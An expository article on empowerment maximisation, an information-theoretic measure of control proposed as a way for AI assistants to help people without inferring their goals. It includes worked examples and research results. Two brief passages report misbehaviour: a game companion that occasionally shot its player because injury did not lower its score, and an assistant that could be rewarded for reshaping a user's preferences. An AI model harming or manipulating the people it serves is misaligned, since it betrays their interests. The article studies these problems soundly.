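# Empowerment maximisation as a way to assist a person without modelling their goals

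## The problem of helping someone whose goals are unknown

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions could influence what happens next. Researchers first proposed it as a general-purpose drive for organisms and robots. Some have since proposed that an artificial assistant should act to raise or protect the empowerment of the person it serves. Such an assistant could help without first working out what the person wants.

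An assistant can misjudge what someone wants even in a very simple setting. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot assistant that operates four doors, A to D, for a person whose destination it does not know. The person wants to go through C, but the assistant watches them, concludes that they are heading for B, and opens the wrong door. Opening all four doors would let the person reach no more places than opening just B and C, because A is too small for them to fit through and D leads to the same place as C.

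### Goal inference and the assistance game

Most work on assistance relies on goal inference, the approach that failed in that example. The assistant estimates the partner's goal from their actions, then acts on that estimate.

The terms for stating this problem precisely come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical feedback. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the person stands and which doors are open. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as taking a step or opening door B. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, an assistant's policy might be to open a shut door nine times in ten when someone is waiting at it. A reward is a number that scores a time step, such as 1 when the person gets through door C and 0 otherwise.

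Discounting reduces the value of later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for getting through the door ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) gives another interpretation, in which the process has a fixed chance of 1 − γ (here one in ten) of ending permanently at each step, with no further reward. The agent's problem is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

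An assistance game puts two agents into this setting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the definition that most later work uses. A partner and an assistant act in the same environment and receive the same reward, R(s, h, a; θ), which depends on the state s, the partner's action h, the assistant's action a and a parameter θ that encodes what the partner wants. The partner knows θ, but the assistant starts with only a probability distribution over it. Both try to maximise the expected value of Σ γ^t R(s_t, h_t, a_t; θ).

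In the game, the assistant shares the person's reward. If it learns from watching people in the morning that they want coffee, it scores when the person gets the coffee. This keeps it from wrongly concluding that it should want coffee too.

A shared reward also gives the partner a reason to teach the assistant. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, the partner makes two office supplies while the assistant watches. The assistant then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples, or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the partner and a staple 1 − θ. A partner with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples and, working alone, would make two of them. But an assistant that assumed the partner was choosing as if alone would learn only that θ is below one half. If it had considered all values of θ equally likely beforehand, it would then make 90 staples, worth 0.51 × 90 = 45.9 to the partner,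 when the mixed batch is worth 50. The partner does better to make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less in the first round but leads the assistant to make the mixed batch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about θ. The assistant can therefore discard the history of the game, provided it keeps that belief up to date.

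Bayes' rule does the updating. For each candidate goal, the assistant multiplies the probability it gave that goal before by the probability that a person with that goal would have done what the partner just did, and then rescales so that the numbers add up to 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, work through a small case that shows how much depends on the inputs. A partner and an assistant take turns placing blocks, and the partner has one of two shapes in mind. At a certain point only a block at the side is a good move for the partner's shape, while the rival shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The assistant assumes that people choose evenly among their best moves. A side block then has probability 1 under the partner's shape and ½ under the rival. If the assistant began with a belief of 0.2 in the partner's shape,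 then after seeing a side block it holds

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The assistant still considers the rival goal more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the partner had put a block on top instead, the assistant would have added the one at the side and completed the same wrong shape. The partner has no move that prevents this whenever the assistant's initial belief in the true goal is below one third. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the assistant treat the partner's moves as partly meant to inform it, much like the deliberate paperclip above.

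Having many candidate goals is less of an obstacle than it used to be. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to build houses alongside a person in a Minecraft-like game with more than 10^400 possible goal structures, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games. Houses have regularities, so an assistant can dig out a foundation while knowing very little about the rest of the house. The assistant still needs a model that predicts what people will do, and Laidlaw and colleagues regard an accurate one as essential.

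### Where goal inference breaks down

Bayes' rule divides belief among the goals on the list, even when the partner's actual goal is missing from it. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who pushes a robot away because she wants it to keep its distance. The robot cannot represent distance from people, so it treats the push as evidence about something else and changes its behaviour in a way she never intended. Tracking uncertainty does not solve this, because the robot is uncertain only about which candidate goal is right, not about whether any of them is.

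One repair is to have the robot also estimate how well its best candidate goal explains what it observes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) gives an example in which the person wants a cup kept away from her body, again something the robot cannot represent. The robot's belief ends up spread over all its candidates, with low confidence in each. This is better than being confidently wrong, but the robot still doesn't know how to help her, and an assistant in that position will often do nothing.

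Even if the person's goal is on the list, the assistant still needs a rule that connects what people want to what they do, and the standard rules are crude. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three. The first assumes that people act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they make mistakes, but that a mistake becomes exponentially less likely the more reward it loses. The third assumes that they trade off reward against randomness in their behaviour. All three treat people as good at getting what they want, apart from some noise.

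People often depart from Boltzmann rationality, for instance by being short-sighted. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a grid with one reward near the bottom and another near the top. A person who looks only a few steps ahead sees the bottom one and walks to it. An assistant that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers from this choice that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much to the person as the top one, so it serves a preference the person does not have.

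Skalse and Abate show mathematically that a very mild error in the behavioural model, the rule linking a person's goals to their actions, can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The assistant cannot simply learn this rule from the same observations. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both a person's goals and their way of pursuing them from a single set of data.

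A person's goals can also change while the assistant is helping. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *I've Changed My Mind* that most earlier work assumes goals stay fixed. In their example, a robot on a building site mixes mortar and fetches sand and water for a mason laying bricks. When rain stops the outdoor work, the crew goes inside to put up drywall, but the site is too loud for anyone to tell the robot. The water it has already brought can still be used to rinse tools, but any more mortar would be wasted. The robot can learn that the goal has changed only by noticing that the mason now reaches for drywall screws.

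Many actions also serve several goals. Chopping vegetables fits both a salad and a stew, so the assistant may not be able to tell for some time that the person has changed plans. If it waits for better evidence, its guess may come too late to help much, but if it guesses early and wrongly, it works against the person until it revises the guess. *MindZero* (2026) notes this problem for assistants that must infer goals step by step.

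An assistant may itself change a person's goals. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should follow. If its training also rewards her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may score better than helping her keep to her plan. Alice would then end up content with a result that would have horrified her earlier self. A better estimate of what Alice wants today would not solve either problem.

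Some goals also do not exist yet when the help begins. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration*, observe that people often come to an AI system without a fully formed intention and discover what they want by working on the task. They still want AI systems to keep explicit, revisable records of goals, which the system may propose and the person endorses. Ghose and colleagues likewise keep goal inference and add a way to detect when the person's goal changes. These failures do not rule out goal inference, but they show that it needs a good deal of knowledge about the person and that an assistant can do harm when some of that knowledge is wrong.

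Even an assistant that correctly guesses a person's goal must decide how much to do for them. Du and colleagues imagine a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Both achieve the goal, but moving the objects leaves the person in charge of the trip.

The alternative is for the assistant to keep its partner's options open without trying to infer the partner's goal. It needs a measure of how much the partner could do, and it acts to keep that measure high.

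### Drives without a task, and influence in bits

An assistant of this kind has no task reward for reaching door C, so it relies on intrinsic motivation instead. The survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a pupil who does maths homework because it is interesting, whereas a pupil who does it for the grade is not intrinsically motivated. For artificial agents, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is intrinsic if the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. Curiosity is a familiar example, since a robot might reward itself whenever its predictions improve, whatever it is predicting.

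The wish to keep one's options open can also drive behaviour. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would immediately say yes, even with no bottle to open and no particular occasion in mind. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, give the similar examples of money for a person, social rank for a chimpanzee and sugar concentration for a bacterium. In each case, having more lets the organism do more, whatever it turns out to need.

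These drives all concern an agent's own options, whereas an assistant is supposed to care about someone else's. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares such an assistant to a good parent, who prepares a child to make choices that matter without prescribing the best outcome. The motive is still intrinsic because no task defines it, but the assistant has to compute it from the situation of the person it is helping.

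To turn "how much someone could do" into a number, researchers use information theory. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about an outcome before anyone has seen it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin flip has 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2, and an outcome that is certain has none.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty that disappears when one learns something else:

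I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Let X be a person's step and Y the place where the person ends up. Someone on an open floor who steps north, east, south or west with equal probability could end up in four places, which makes 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the step removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. Put walls on every side and the person stays where they are whatever they try: 0 bits. Now take the walls away and let a machine drop the person at random on one of the four squares, regardless of the step. The outcome is as varied as it was on the open floor, but the step says nothing about it, and the mutual information is 0 again. Variety counts as influence only when it depends on what the person does.

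The last tool is the noisy channel, a connection that carries signals from a sender to a receiver and sometimes garbles them. An example is a two-way switch that does the opposite of what it should 11 times in 100. Someone who uses both positions equally often sends about half a bit of information with each press, which is the most the switch allows. This maximum is the channel's capacity. Someone who always presses the same side sends no information, but the capacity is still about half a bit because it depends on the switch, not on how anyone uses it. Empowerment is the capacity of a channel whose input is an agent's actions and whose output is a later state of the world.

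## Empowerment as potential influence on the future

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced the definition in *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control*. They wanted a way to score how good any organism's or robot's situation is without designing the score for its particular body and task. They took a hint from board games such as Othello, where a player with more possible moves does better on average. But counting moves can mislead, because several actions may have the same result, and one action may have different results on different occasions. Channel capacity accounts for both problems.

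Suppose an agent may carry out any sequence of n actions it likes. Its empowerment is the most information about that sequence that could show up in its sensors n steps later:

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the agent's starting state, A is the sequence of n actions, S′ is the agent's sensor reading after the last action, and p(a) is the probability of each sequence a. Many later papers assume that the agent sees everything relevant, so S′ is the later state. Empowerment is zero when every sequence leads to the same reading or to the same probability distribution over readings.

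### Potential and causal influence

The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, including ways the agent would never adopt. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing an organism's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. In the earlier example, someone who walks north across the open floor every day still has 2 bits of empowerment.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the maximising distribution as "a device for scoring the state". An agent that seeks empowerment computes this score for the states it could move to and heads for the one with the highest score. It does not have to act out the distribution by moving at random. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, give a football example that they credit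 to Polani. A player with the ball could send it almost anywhere, so the player's empowerment over the ball is high. In front of an open goal the same player will only shoot, so effective empowerment, the influence that comes from actual behaviour, is much lower.

Empowerment is also a causal measure, unlike mutual information alone. Belikov describes a dealer who draws a card at random at each step and stacks it on the table. A robot waves left if the card is red and right if it is black. After k cards, anyone who looks through the stack can work out every wave, so the waves and the stack share k bits of mutual information. Yet the robot has no influence over the stack, because the cards caused the waves.

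To rule out such cases, Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment using actions picked by a random source, unconnected to anything else in the system, rather than by their usual causes. Any correlation between that source and the later state must then come through the actions. In the card table example, the robot waves at random whatever the card shows. The stack then carries no information about the waves, so the robot's empowerment over it is zero.

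An experimenter can measure the effects of actions by trying them at random and recording what happens. According to Salge and colleagues, past records can replace such trials only if nothing else drives both the actions and the readings, and the readings do not influence the actions.

### Working out the number

A person in a powered wheelchair is at a junction where they can push the joystick left or right. If the chair always obeys, they have 1 bit of empowerment. With four reliable exits, they would have 2 bits, as on the open floor.

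Now suppose the chair turns the wrong way one time in ten. Someone who pushes each way equally often ends up on the left half the time and on the right half the time, so the uncertainty about the outcome is still 1 bit. Knowing the push no longer removes all of it. What remains is the entropy of a 90–10 split:

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

The person's empowerment is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. No other mix of pushes gives a higher value, because two outcomes have at most 1 bit of uncertainty and both pushes are equally unreliable.

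Next, suppose the chair also has a broken button that turns it left or right with equal probability. The person now has three actions instead of two, but their empowerment stays at 0.531 bits. Pressing the button conveys no information to someone observing the outcome, so the best distribution over actions never uses it. If the third action instead reliably stopped the chair at the junction, it would add an outcome that nobody could confuse with the other two, and empowerment would rise to 1.29 bits.

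Symmetry made the best distribution easy to guess here. When it isn't, researchers use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The guess must give every action some probability, since the algorithm can never raise a zero. Each round begins by working out the average outcome q(s′), which is the probability of each outcome when the agent draws its action from the current guess. The algorithm then measures how far each action's own outcomes differ from that average:

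d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / q(s′)].

The algorithm multiplies each p(a) by 2^d(a) and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the probability of actions that stand out from the average. It then estimates empowerment as the average of d(a) under the new probabilities, and repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing.

For the wheelchair with the broken button, the algorithm starts by giving each action a probability of one third. On average, the outcomes are half left and half right. Each push of the joystick has d = 0.531. The button's outcomes match the average, so its d is 0. In the first round, the algorithm multiplies the weight of each push by 2^0.531 = 1.445 and leaves the button's weight unchanged. After rescaling, each push has probability 0.371 and the button has probability 0.257. The average outcome stays the same, so every later round applies the same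 factors.

| Rounds | Push left | Push right | Broken button | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.354 |
| 1 | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.257 | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.403 | 0.403 | 0.193 | 0.428 |
| 5 | 0.463 | 0.463 | 0.074 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.494 | 0.494 | 0.012 | 0.524 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.0003 | 0.531 |

The algorithm takes little compute for three actions, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five actions has 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. The agent also needs a separate calculation for every state it might compare. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid the exact calculation in large environments by training a collection of behaviours, called skills, and testing how well a classifier can identify the agent's skill from the results. This gives a lower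 bound on empowerment, since better skills might exist.

### Uncertainty, reachable states and reward

A screen that shows one of 256 noise patterns at random has 8 bits of entropy, but the viewer has zero empowerment over it because nothing they do affects which pattern appears. A viewer with a working remote control and 256 channels has 8 bits of empowerment. Belikov notes that a noise source can trap an artificial agent that seeks out whatever it fails to predict. An agent that seeks empowerment ignores the noise, but it can get stuck playing with a switch that has many settings.

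In a world without chance, each action sequence leads to one outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, calculate this for an agent on an endless grid that can step in four directions or stay put. In n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 squares, which is 5 squares (2.32 bits) after one step, 13 (3.70 bits) after two and 61 (5.93 bits) after five. The number of actions doesn't matter in itself, so an agent with a hundred actions and only one perceivable result has zero empowerment.

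When actions have uncertain outcomes, empowerment no longer depends only on the number of outcomes a person can reach. If someone can aim for any of three rooms, but reaches the intended one only 60% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, they have only 0.21 bits of empowerment. Someone who can reliably reach either of two rooms has more, at one bit.

The formula for empowerment does not include reward. A passenger on a flight home has low empowerment for the next few hours because they can do very little, even though the flight is taking them where they want to be. Salge and colleagues conclude that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal that lies in a low-empowerment state. Whether empowerment still tends to go along with reward is a separate question.

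### Horizon

The horizon, or number of steps ahead over which empowerment is calculated, can change which states score highest. Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every square of a 10 × 10 maze. With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on the walls right next to the agent and ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits. A small enclosed space can then score as high as an open field, provided the walls are at least one step away. With a horizon of ten steps, values range from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and reflect how well each square connects to the rest of the maze.

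A short horizon can miss influence altogether. In an example of Belikov's, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, then sees a 1 if its choices differed and a 0 if they were the same. The first choice has no visible effect, and knowing only the second doesn't help predict the outcome, which also depends on the first. The influence of the single actions therefore adds up to 0 bits, but treating the two choices as one sequence gives 1 bit, because the agent can decide in advance what it will see.

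Very long horizons have the opposite problem. With 100 steps, the agent in the maze could reach any of the 100 squares from any other, so every square would have the same empowerment, log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. The agent would have no reason to prefer one square over another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an all-powerful agent sees no structure in the world.

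If the world contains irreversible accidents, a long horizon can reduce every empowerment score to zero. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) sample possible paths for a moving robot and discard any that end in a collision. If the horizon is too long, every sampled path may crash, and if it is too short, the paths reveal little about danger. They suggest setting the horizon to the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed. This is sensible for avoiding walls, but it relies on knowing what the measure is for, because the definition of empowerment doesn't specify a horizon.

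### What counts as an outcome

Empowerment depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on their infinite grid and gave the agent five steps. If the box doesn't move, it blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls from 5.93 to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can push the box and also see it, empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because two routes to the same square can now leave the box in different places. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box doesn't change empowerment, because the agent can't sense the effect of pushing it.

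Empowerment also counts trivial differences if the sensors detect them. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the feeling in each hand counts too. With very detailed sensors, almost every action produces a different observation. Wilson and colleagues had this problem with a software package that simulated a rat in a maze. It recorded the rat's position, its reward and the available clue separately, which made 24 possible observations, and every action led to a different one. Empowerment was therefore at its maximum from the first step and could not show whether the rat had moved to a better position. They had to build a simpler version with four observations.

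Researchers therefore have to choose which outcomes to include, and that choice involves a judgement about what matters, even though no one has specified a task. In the survival game Crafter, Ji and colleagues measure an agent's influence only over its inventory. Agents trained this way gathered resources and built shelters at night when enemies appeared. If the measure had included health and hunger, an agent could have scored by controlling those values precisely, which would include learning to make itself less healthy.

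When actions and sensor readings are continuous, calculating empowerment also requires an assumption about noise. Without noise, if a robot could move any exact distance and its sensors measured the result perfectly, a single movement could carry unlimited information and empowerment would be infinite. Noise makes it finite. In the simplest case, where the noise follows a bell curve and the agent's actions have limited power, empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + P/N), where P is the strength of the action's effect and N is the strength of the noise. For example, an effect 15 times as strong as the noise gives 2 bits.

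Rounding readings to whole numbers also makes empowerment finite, but it can make an agent's influence seem to differ between positions when it doesn't. Salge and colleagues consider an agent on a line that moves 0.2 at a time. From 1.0, every step rounds to 1, but from 1.5 a step can round to 1 or 2, so the agent seems to have more influence at 1.5. Daubt and Redder replace capacity with the logarithm of the volume of space the robot can safely reach. In a simulated drone task with 100 obstacle layouts, combining this score with the usual navigation reward raised the success rate from 82% to as much as 99%.

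### Acting with and without feedback

The 2005 definition is open-loop, meaning the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without observing what happens. A closed-loop agent can react to what it sees along the way. People nearly always act this way, and it can make a large difference.

Suppose the wheelchair's controls are reversed on half of all trips, and a lamp on the armrest shows whether they are reversed a moment after the person sets off. If the person must choose which way to push before setting off, they are equally likely to end up on either side whichever they choose, so their open-loop empowerment over which side they reach is 0 bits. If they can look at the lamp before choosing, they can follow a plan such as "go left, whichever push that takes", and their empowerment is 1 bit. Ji and colleagues use closed-loop plans like this as the channel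 input, instead of fixed sequences of actions.

Another approach keeps the actions as the input but changes how it counts the information. Ordinary mutual information is no longer safe once actions respond to what the agent sees, because, as at the card table, it also picks up the world's influence on the actions. Directed information removes that part:

I(A → S) = Σ over t of I(A₁, …, A_t; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}).

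Directed information measures, at each step, how much the actions so far reveal about the new state beyond what the earlier states revealed. The robot whose waves copy the dealer's cards scores zero, because its waves reveal nothing about the next card that the earlier cards don't. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) traces the use of directed information for empowerment to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 work. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel et al., 2025) generalises it to arbitrary windows of time and notes that it equals ordinary mutual information when influence runs in only one direction.

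Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply directed information to the agent's whole path, not just its final state. The resulting empowerment value is always at least as large as the open-loop value, because an agent that can react can also choose any open-loop sequence, and the path includes the final state.

Counting whole paths instead of final squares can change empowerment even when nothing is uncertain. On the endless grid, two steps can end on 13 squares but follow 25 paths, so counting paths raises empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. The increase comes entirely from different routes to the same square, so it matters to a person only if they care which route they take.

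Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make the calculation much harder and, in most settings, make little difference. A small difference is plausible in a maze where nothing happens by chance, since there is nothing to react to, but less plausible for a person whose surroundings keep changing, especially when another agent is acting in them.

### Control an agent has and control it believes it has

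The lamp on the wheelchair also shows that knowledge affects empowerment. A person who never finds out whether the controls are reversed has no influence over which way the chair goes, while one who knows before setting off has a full bit of empowerment in the same chair. Salge and colleagues give the general rule that, averaged over situations, an agent that can't tell them apart has at most as much empowerment as one that partly can, which has at most as much as one that always knows the exact state.

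An agent may also be wrong about what its actions do. Wilson and colleagues call empowerment objective when the calculation uses the true effects of actions, and subjective when it uses the effects the agent expects. Someone who wrongly believes a door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment, while the reverse is true of someone who turns a thermostat dial without knowing it is disconnected.

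Wilson and colleagues track the subjective value in a small maze, where a simulated rat can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side, chosen at random, has cheese and the other has an electric shock. The cue shows which side has the cheese. Once the rat goes left or right, it stays there and keeps getting the cheese or the shock.

At the start the rat has three actions but only 1 bit of empowerment. Left and right both offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so to the rat they are the same action. If it goes right and finds cheese, its empowerment drops to 0 bits, because it will get only cheese from then on. If it visits the cue first, it learns where left and right lead. All three actions then have different results it can predict, so its empowerment rises to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits.

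The rat's empowerment rises because it resolves its uncertainty about which of two mazes it is in. Its beliefs about the maze are accurate throughout, so the rise does not come from correcting a mistake. Information can therefore empower someone without changing anything physical in their surroundings. Eating the cheese gives the rat what it wanted but leaves it with no influence.

Neither value quite captures what an agent can really do, because people get little use from options they don't know about and none from options they only imagine they have. Wilson and colleagues would like a measure of "true empowerment" that accounts for both mistaken beliefs and the way preferences limit the actions someone would consider, but they have no workable definition of it.

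### Why high-empowerment states are central

In Klyubin and colleagues' maze, squares with high empowerment tended to be a short distance from the other squares. Salge and colleagues report that Tom Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar pattern in 2008 in a grid with a movable box and in random networks. The pattern broke down when the box lay beyond the agent's horizon. These were correlations in particular examples, and nobody had proved a general connection.

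Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, supply one. They use the closed-loop version and look at the agent's state at a random future time, set by the discount factor γ, so that a larger γ means a longer horizon. Each plan gives the agent some probability of being in each state at that time. Let P(s) be the set of all such distributions that the agent could produce from state s. Ji and colleagues prove that

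E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D(p ‖ q),

where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s′) log₂ [p(s′) / q(s′)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how badly a prediction q fits when outcomes actually follow p.

An observer who must predict where the agent will be, without knowing its plan, chooses the single prediction q that minimises the worst possible error. The error that remains is the agent's empowerment. Geometrically, q is the centre of the set of futures the agent could bring about, and empowerment is the distance from that centre to the farthest of them. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to wherever this distance is largest.

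The wheelchair example has the same geometry. The observer's best prediction, a 50–50 split between left and right, is the centre. Pushing the joystick left produces a 90–10 split, which is 0.531 bits from the centre, and pushing it right produces the reverse split at the same distance. The broken button produces the predicted split, so its distance is zero. These distances are the d(a) of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which shifts probability towards actions farther from the centre. Ji and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, all the plans the agent uses are equally far from the centre and no other plan is farther.

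How central a state is in this sense depends on which futures the agent can reach from it, not only on where the agent stands. In one grid world, an agent starts at the bottom of a hallway, and a key at the top opens areas it can't otherwise enter. An agent trained to seek high empowerment first fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the grid. Without the key, its empowerment in the middle would be lower because it could reach fewer futures from there.

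A second result explains why maximising empowerment draws an agent to doorways. Suppose an agent keeps restarting from the same state and picks a plan at random each time, until one attempt ends in a particular target state. If it instead used a plan suited to that target from the start, the expected number of attempts would fall by some factor. In worlds with a finite number of separate states, empowerment is the average logarithm of that factor when the agent's plans are as distinct as possible. For example, with four exits and a reliable plan for each, reaching a particular exit takes four attempts on average with random plans and one with the right plan, so the factor is 4 and empowerment is 2 bits.

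From a doorway, committing to go left or right leads quickly to different rooms, so the saving is large, whereas from a far corner most plans begin with the same walk to the door. Ji and colleagues tested this in grids divided by a wall with a narrow opening. With γ = 0.5, a horizon of about two steps, the highest values were at the door in one grid and in the middle of each half in another. With γ = 0.95, a horizon of about twenty steps, the highest values followed the door's location.

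The first theorem holds for worlds with or without chance, unlike the older argument from counting squares. It proves that high-empowerment states give access to widely different futures, but not that the agent wants any of them. It also concerns where an agent should be, not what it should do there. Ji and colleagues picture a hiker and a mountain peak with many trails leading down. A hiker who maximises empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every step down one trail puts the others further out of reach.

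## Making another agent's empowerment the motive

An assistant that maximised only its own empowerment would have no particular reason to help anyone, and it might avoid people altogether. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, simulated a robot that shuts down whenever a person is within a fixed distance. The robot's empowerment is highest well away from people. Inside the shutdown distance it is zero, because none of the robot's actions has any effect. A little further out it is still reduced, because the person might step closer and the robot can't predict where they will go.

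Two agents that each act in their own interest do not reliably cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated two agents connected by a tendon, each maximising its own empowerment. The agents cooperated when they were about equally strong, but one came to dominate the other when their strengths differed.

Shah and colleagues also define an altruistic agent, which differs from a self-interested one in a single respect. Both look at the state s′ that each of their own actions would lead to, but the altruistic agent scores that state by someone else's empowerment:

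self-interested: choose the action that maximises E_self(s′)

altruistic: choose the action that maximises E_other(s′).

Suppose a person in a reliable wheelchair is at a junction where they can turn left, turn right or wait. They have log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of empowerment. If the assistant is standing in the left-hand corridor, trying to turn left has the same result as waiting, which leaves the person with 1 bit. An altruistic assistant steps aside without needing to know whether the person wanted to go left.

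### Coupled empowerment maximisation

An assistant usually has to keep itself working too. In *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* (2016), Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues proposed that an agent maximise its own empowerment plus or minus that of others. They ran no experiments, but expected that adding others' empowerment would produce support and subtracting it would produce antagonism. For example, they imagined a drawing program that challenges a human artist by offering only thick brushes. They also noted that an agent that changes someone else's empowerment gains some control over them.

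Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied the principle to a dungeon game. The assistant is a computer-controlled character that accompanies the player, its partner. On each turn it picks the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 · E(partner) + 0.3 · E(assistant → partner) + 0.2 · E(assistant).

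The first term is the partner's empowerment and the last is the assistant's. The middle term is transfer empowerment, the capacity of a channel from one agent's actions to another agent's sensors. Here it measures how much the assistant could affect what the partner later perceives. Guckelsberger and colleagues added it to keep the assistant in "operational proximity", where it can make a difference to the partner. This can be far from the partner, since a character that can unlock doors from a distant terminal may help most by staying at the terminal.

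The middle term measures any influence on the partner, helpful or harmful. Blocking the partner's path changes what they perceive, just as a rescue does, so distinguishing the two depends on the term for the partner's own empowerment.

To compare its actions, the assistant first predicts where each would leave the partner after the enemies have moved, and calculates the partner's empowerment there. It then calculates the other two terms in the states that could follow the partner's next move. The horizon is two actions. Each character senses its own position, orientation and health, along with anything within two squares. The assistant can't sense the partner's health, so its own empowerment alone would give it no reason to protect the partner.

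### What the assistant did in the dungeon

Guckelsberger and colleagues built a few small scenes, each meant to test one duty of a good companion. In one, an enemy was about to shoot the partner. Death would cut the partner's empowerment to zero, so the assistant killed the enemy. It did this whenever the weight on the partner's empowerment was above zero, whatever the weights on the other two terms. Positions from which the assistant could take the bullet itself also scored well.

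This worked only when the partner had fewer health points than there were steps in the assistant's horizon. In many games a character with one health point left moves and fights as well as one with ten, so an injury doesn't reduce empowerment until death is a step or two away. Salge told Quanta Magazine (*How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, 2017) that the assistant ignored the loss of the first eight or nine points out of ten, and occasionally shot the player itself because doing so made no difference to its score.

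Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this by making injured characters less capable in the assistant's calculations. An action has its normal effect with probability h/h_max, the character's current health divided by its maximum, and otherwise the character stands idle. At full health, a character in the open that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment over its position of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. At half health, half of its steps fail, and its empowerment falls to 1 bit. With this rule, the assistant protected the partner from injury as well as death.

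Another scene has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. The assistant's own empowerment is low in the corridor because it can't move sideways there, so an assistant guided only by its own empowerment would stay in the middle of its room. The assistant followed its partner through the corridor when its influence over the partner was given a weight of at least 0.3.

Standing right beside the partner would block one of their moves, so the assistant preferred the diagonal squares, where it was close enough to have an effect but out of the way. But it also kept out of the partner's line of fire, because it had no model of what the partner would do and treated every available move as equally likely, including shooting the assistant. Adding a "trust" rule, which removes any partner action likely to reduce the assistant's empowerment from above zero to zero, stopped the assistant from treating its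 partner as a threat.

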